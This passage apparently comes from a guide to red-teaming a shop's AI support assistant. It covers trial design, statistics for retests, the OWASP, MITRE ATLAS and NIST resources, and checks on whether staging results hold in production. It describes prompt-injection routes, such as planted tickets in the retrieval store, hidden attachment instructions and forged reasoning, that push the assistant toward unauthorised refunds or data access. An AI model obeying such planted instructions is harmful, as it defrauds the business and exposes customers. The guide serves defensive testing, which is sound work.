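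The trials must also be independent. Some gateways cache replies and return the same one to an identical prompt, in which case 60 trials amount to one. The assistant's memory could also carry a note from one trial to the next. Testers can avoid both problems by turning off caching and starting every trial from the same stored state.

None of these figures covers attacks that the testers didn't try. They describe only the one ticket that was repeated sixty times, or the mix of sixty tickets that the team happened to write, whereas an attacker will look for whatever works. For example, a team that had tried only the plain commands in the tests by Ye and colleagues could have reported a low upper bound and missed the forged reasoning, which worked far more often.

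Trying new kinds of attack helps with this problem, which more trials of the same kind don't solve. Testers can reword a ticket, hide its instruction in an attachment or spread the attack over a long conversation. OWASP notes that a model's restrictions may hold on the first turn and fail by the tenth, and recommends testing single messages and longer conversations separately.

Testing also has to continue after launch. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that applies the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

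### Reporting and retesting

A finding should give the attack path, the access the tester started with, the steps, and the number of trials and successes at each stage. It should also record the versions of the model, prompt and plugins, because changing any of them may change the success rate. The report contains working attacks, so it needs as much protection as the red-team machine.

The report should also list what the team did not test. OWASP treats such gaps as findings. For example, if the testers had no time to try emails as a route into the document store, the report should state this so that managers don't assume the route is safe.

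After a fix, the team repeats the original test and tries variations on it, because a developer might have added a filter that blocks only the exact wording in the report. The team also checks that ordinary requests still work, since a plugin that refuses every refund would pass all the attack tests.

A retest needs enough trials to distinguish a real improvement from luck. Suppose an attack worked in 2 of 60 trials before a fix and none of 60 afterwards. If the fix had no effect, there would be about a 25% chance that both successes came before it. With 6 successes before the fix and none after, that chance falls to 1.4%. The shop could run more trials or choose a fix that it can verify directly, such as an ownership check in the plugin.

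The team can keep successful attacks as automated tests and run them whenever the prompt, model, plugins or permissions change. It should also run some on a schedule, because a provider may update a hosted model even when the shop changes nothing.

### What do OWASP, MITRE and NIST contribute?

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) is an introduction for teams planning their first assessment. It divides the work into four areas: the model, the safeguards and prompts around it, the wider system, and its behaviour in use with people and other agents. Teams can use these areas to check their scope, since sending hostile prompts to the bare model covers only one of them.

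OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* lists a newer publication, the GenAI Red Teaming Manual. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it, describes eight phases, from planning to fixing faults. In one phase, testers map the trust boundaries, data flows and safeguards, then add known types of attack to produce a test plan. In another, they check whether an attack can persist beyond a single conversation. The Manual also covers measures such as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is useful when attackers can keep trying. Version 1.0 was still open for public comment in July 2026.

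The AI Exchange is more useful for writing individual tests. For example, its prompt injection procedure recommends sending attacks through the same filters and retrieval steps as in production, and pairing each attack with a way to detect whether it succeeded.

MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Release 2026.07 of *ATLAS* (2026) groups techniques under 16 tactics, which are an attacker's immediate aims. The entry for one tactic, lateral movement, lists vector databases and AI agents as possible targets. An analyst can check each part of the shop's map against these tactics for attacks that the plan has missed.

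ATLAS also labels each technique by the strength of the evidence that it works. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" techniques as those shown to work in research, "demonstrated" ones as those that have worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" ones as those attackers have used in real incidents. These labels can help the shop decide what to test first, but they don't measure how likely an attack on it is. A technique labelled only "feasible" may still be easy to use against an assistant with a carelessly built plugin.

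*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the ATLAS catalogue every month. A plan should therefore record which release it used. The project also produced the first playbooks for imitating attacks, including prompt injection against a company's chatbot. The shop also needs MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, for ordinary steps such as stealing a password or moving between servers. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) describes version 20, released in October, which adds techniques that target or use AI.

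NIST, the US standards agency, mainly contributes shared terms and ways to manage risk. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft published in November, classifies attacks and defences and includes a glossary. It organises attacks by the stage of a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Capabilities and knowledge correspond to the "starting access" column in the shop's plan, where vague wording can make a result impossible to interpret. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and expects it to inform future assessment guides. The comment period runs until 18 December 2026, so the terms may still change.

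NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, organises AI risks by the outcomes in the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework, which can help the shop fit its findings into an existing security programme. NIST's May slides (2026) also list separate controls for generative AI, agentic AI and AI development.

For a small team like the shop's, the AI Exchange and ATLAS are probably the best places to start because they lead most directly to tests. The fact that the shop's staging token works in production comes from its own inventory, not from either of these resources.

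### Do staging results apply to production?

A staging test may not show how production behaves. Staging and production have different records, credentials and payment services, and someone may have changed the prompt in one but not the other. An attack that fails in staging might work in production, or the reverse.

The objection is stronger for some results than others. If the refund plugin in staging never checks ownership, and production runs the same code and settings, the fault almost certainly exists there too. The success rate of a planted ticket is much less certain to carry over, because it depends on the other documents in the store. The result of a firewall rule test applies to production only if production uses the same rule.

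OWASP advises testing with the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as production. Some differences have to remain; for example, a test should not pay out real refunds. The team can record each difference, work out how it might change the result, and run a small production check where it matters.

| Difference | Possible effect on the result | Limited production check |
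|---|---|---|
| Production has far more tickets | The search may return a planted ticket less often than in staging | Compare the planted ticket's similarity score with the scores of real tickets, without adding it to the store |
| Production uses the real payment service | It may accept requests that the test service refuses | Buy a cheap item from a tester's account, refund it, then request a second refund |
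| Database roles may differ | The assistant may be able to read more in production | Compare the permissions, then try to read one invented customer's order as another |
| Content filters may differ | An attack blocked in staging may get through | Compare the settings and send a harmless phrase that the filter should block |
| Busy staff approve large refunds | They may check less carefully than testers do | With managers' consent, put one invented request in the approval queue |

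A tester can do the similarity check by turning the planted ticket into a vector separately. Suppose the application adds the five closest tickets to the prompt. If the planted ticket scores higher than the fifth-closest real ticket, it would have reached the model. This works for a simple vector search, but if production uses a reranker, the reranker has to score the planted ticket too.

Production checks should use invented customers, small amounts and as few attempts as possible, and someone who can stop the checks should be watching. Testers should not put a hostile ticket in a store that serves real customers, because a customer's question could retrieve it before anyone deletes it.

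These limits rule out running 60 attacks on the live assistant, so the estimate of how often the model follows instructions in a planted ticket still has to come from staging. The production checks test the assumptions behind that estimate and the controls that should prevent harm when the model does follow them. If production accepts a request that staging refused, the shop should find out why before it relies on any other staging result for the same part.
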